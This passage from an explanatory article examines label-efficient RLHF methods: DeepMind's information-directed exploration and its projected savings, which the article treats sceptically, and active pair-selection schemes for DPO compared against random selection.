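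An algorithm can also waste labels by comparing the wrong responses with each other. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study an existing algorithm that favors responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to a benchmark. In their example, there is one good response and two equally bad ones. If the good response doesn't come up early, the algorithm may keep comparing the two bad ones, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one. They prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays well below the optimum for about $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ comparisons, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. When $R/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 comparisons. They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy instead. DeepMind's rule targets uncertain differences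 directly, but it can choose only among the 16 responses the policy has just written.

### The tenfold saving and the 1,000-fold projection

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At the assumed price of $1 per comparison, labeling would cost less than $20,000 instead of $200,000.

To project the saving further, Asghari and colleagues fit a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ choices:

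$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of choices at which the win rate would be 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two algorithms' win rates equal gives the number of offline choices that would match $n$ choices with exploration. That number is proportional to $n^{\,b_1/b_2}$, where $b_1$ belongs to exploration and $b_2$ to offline RLHF. Dividing by $n$ gives the label saving, which is proportional to

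$$n^{\,b_1/b_2 - 1}.$$

The saving grows from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100, while the number of choices grows from 20,000 to a million, a factor of 50. The exponent is therefore $\ln 100/\ln 50 \approx 1.18$, and $b_1$ must be about 2.18 times $b_2$. The projection implies the following savings between those two points.

| Choices with exploration | Label saving | Offline choices needed |
|---|---|---|
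| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 1.5 million |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Only the first row is a measurement. The offline data end at 200,000 choices, so any saving much above tenfold depends on extrapolating the offline curve. The last row extrapolates that curve by a factor of 5,000 and the exploration curve by a factor of 5.

Small errors in the fit would change the result greatly. If $b_1$ were twice $b_2$ instead of 2.18 times, the saving at a million choices would be 500-fold, and if it were 1.5 times, the saving would be about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. A 9-billion-parameter policy may reach its limit well before that, and offline RLHF may level off at a lower win rate, in which case the saving would have no finite value.

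A very large saving can also occur because the baseline improves little with more labels. Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues' finding that current RLHF methods improve little with more preference data. No developer would buy a billion comparisons, so the win rate at a million choices would be a better measure of the practical benefit than the savings ratio.

### How much of the gain comes from machine labels

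All four algorithms train the policy on the reward model's estimates for newly sampled responses, so the tenfold saving is relative to another way of using a reward model. The threefold reduction reported for D2PO, in contrast, is relative to a baseline without machine labels.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, which is closer to online DPO. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF. Learning directly from fresh choices therefore worked better than using a reward model trained on old ones, as it did on D2PO's Word Collector task, and combining fresh choices with a reward model worked better still.

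This is the experiment's most direct evidence that a reward model helps, but the researchers give few details of the version without one and may have spent less effort tuning it. If that version trained only on the compared pairs, it also had at most a quarter as many pairs per step as online RLHF, so the advantage could come from the additional training as well as from the reward model's judgments. The researchers don't report how many more choices that version would have needed to catch up.

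Periodic RLHF gives the clearest evidence that comparing the latest policy's responses helps. It trains in the same way as offline RLHF but collects later choices on newer responses, and it did better. However, it first updates the policy after 25,600 choices, so the two are still identical at 20,000. Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in several other ways, including the nudge and the best-against-worst pairs, so comparing it with offline RLHF can't isolate the effect of newer responses.

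The effect of choosing queries is easier to isolate because information-directed exploration uses the same updates as online RLHF. Its reward model has a more complex output network, but the researchers found that this network didn't improve the other algorithms. Information-directed exploration had the highest win rates of the four algorithms. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already found that choosing queries with an uncertainty model could greatly reduce the number of queries needed. They updated only the reward model, so the gain didn't depend on improving the policy between queries.

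Nobody ran offline DPO on the 200,000 choices, so the saving over DPO could be more than tenfold, since relabeling with a reward model beat DPO in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. It could also be smaller, because PPO with a reward model did worse than offline DPO on two of four tasks in the D2PO experiments.

### Choosing queries for DPO

A team can also choose which response pairs to label and train on the labels with DPO, without a separate reward model. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO's implicit reward to choose the pairs. In each round, the latest policy writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts. The algorithm picks the 128 pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, and GPT-4 labels them. DPO training then starts again from the original model on all the labels so far.

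This rule would pick pair C in the earlier example. It is meant to find cases where the policy is confident and wrong, because the DPO loss gives those the most weight. It found many such cases in their data.

Google DeepMind tested the method on movie reviews and Reddit summaries, using policies with about 800 million parameters and averaging results over nine runs. It compared the policies' reviews with the original model's, and their summaries with human-written ones.

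| Labels | Reviews, random pairs | Reviews, largest gap | Summaries, random pairs | Summaries, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 384 | not reported | not reported | 55% | 58% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | not reported | not reported |

Muldrew and colleagues report win-rate gains of 1 to 6 points. They don't report how many labels were saved, but the table allows a rough estimate. For reviews, random selection would need about 450 labels to match 256 chosen ones and about 700 to match 512, which are savings by factors of about 1.8 and 1.4. For summaries, 256 chosen labels did as well as 512 random ones, which would be a factor of 2. But the summary win rates have standard errors of about one point, and random selection gained only one point between 256 and 512 labels, so the true factor could be quite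 different.

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the same rule worked well on a Gemma model but did worse than random selection on Llama 2. They suggest the rule works early on, when confident predictions are often wrong. Once the implicit reward becomes more accurate, a large gap usually means the policy already has the right answer.

Their own method looks for pairs that would change the policy in a new way. For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the difference in implicit reward, which is the direction in parameter space that widens the gap between the two responses. The method picks the pair with the largest value of

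$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where the matrix $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs labeled so far. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the first ten labeled pairs all have the same gradient, of length 1. An eleventh pair with that gradient would score $\sqrt{1/11}$, or 0.30, while a pair with a gradient at right angles to it would score 1.

A full language model's gradient is too large to store for every pair, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added parameters and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise response length would influence the selection.

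In each round, the researchers choose 50 pairs out of 3,000 for labeling. Public reward models trained on human preferences supply the labels and also score the final policies. With equal numbers of labels, policies trained on the chosen pairs generally got higher rewards than those trained on random pairs, but the researchers don't report how many labels this would save. They note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, and in one of their tests the advantage over random selection had disappeared by the last round.

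*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports less favorable results from experiments with policies of up to 7 billion parameters. It combines the largest-gap rule with a preference for prompts on which the policy's responses vary most. This selection gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes prevent a collapse in benchmark accuracy. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to be harmless with a safety reward model as the judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but stayed level with chosen pairs. The drop varied widely between runs because only some of them collapsed.

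This doesn't refute DeepMind's result, because the two algorithms choose pairs by different criteria. DeepMind's ensemble measures how reliable its reward estimates are, while the largest-gap rule has no such measure for the implicit reward. DeepMind's selection also adds little computation, because online RLHF generates 16 responses per prompt anyway. Asghari and colleagues put the label savings from earlier work on active exploration, which used narrower sets of prompts, at two- to fivefold. Their own savings are higher partly because their method combines query selection with online training.

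### From the simulator to real annotators

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the DeepMind experiment or tested the algorithm with human annotators. Replication would be difficult because the prompts are internal and Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to provide enough detail to reproduce the results. The newsletter The Weekly Salt covers the work in its issue *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. The reviewer finds the improvement within the simulator convincing, but is more cautious about the 1,000-fold figure, which comes from fitted curves, and about whether the results would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger base models.

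The simulator generates its choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes, so the model only has to learn the scores. Real annotators have different tastes, get tired and misread responses, so their choices would fit the formula less well, which could affect the label savings. If two groups of annotators consistently disagree about a pair, more labels won't settle which response is better, although the ensemble should eventually predict a toss-up for such a pair and stop choosing it.

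The schedule would also be a practical problem. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices take about 313 rounds, and each round has to wait for the labels from the one before. A vendor that delivers labels once a week would need six years. If 64 annotators worked at the same time and took a minute per comparison, the labeling would take a little over five hours, plus the time for sampling and training between rounds. Larger batches would be easier to organize, but the published experiments tested only updates after every 64 choices and after every 25,600, so they don't show how much of the saving would remain at, say, 1,000 choices per update.
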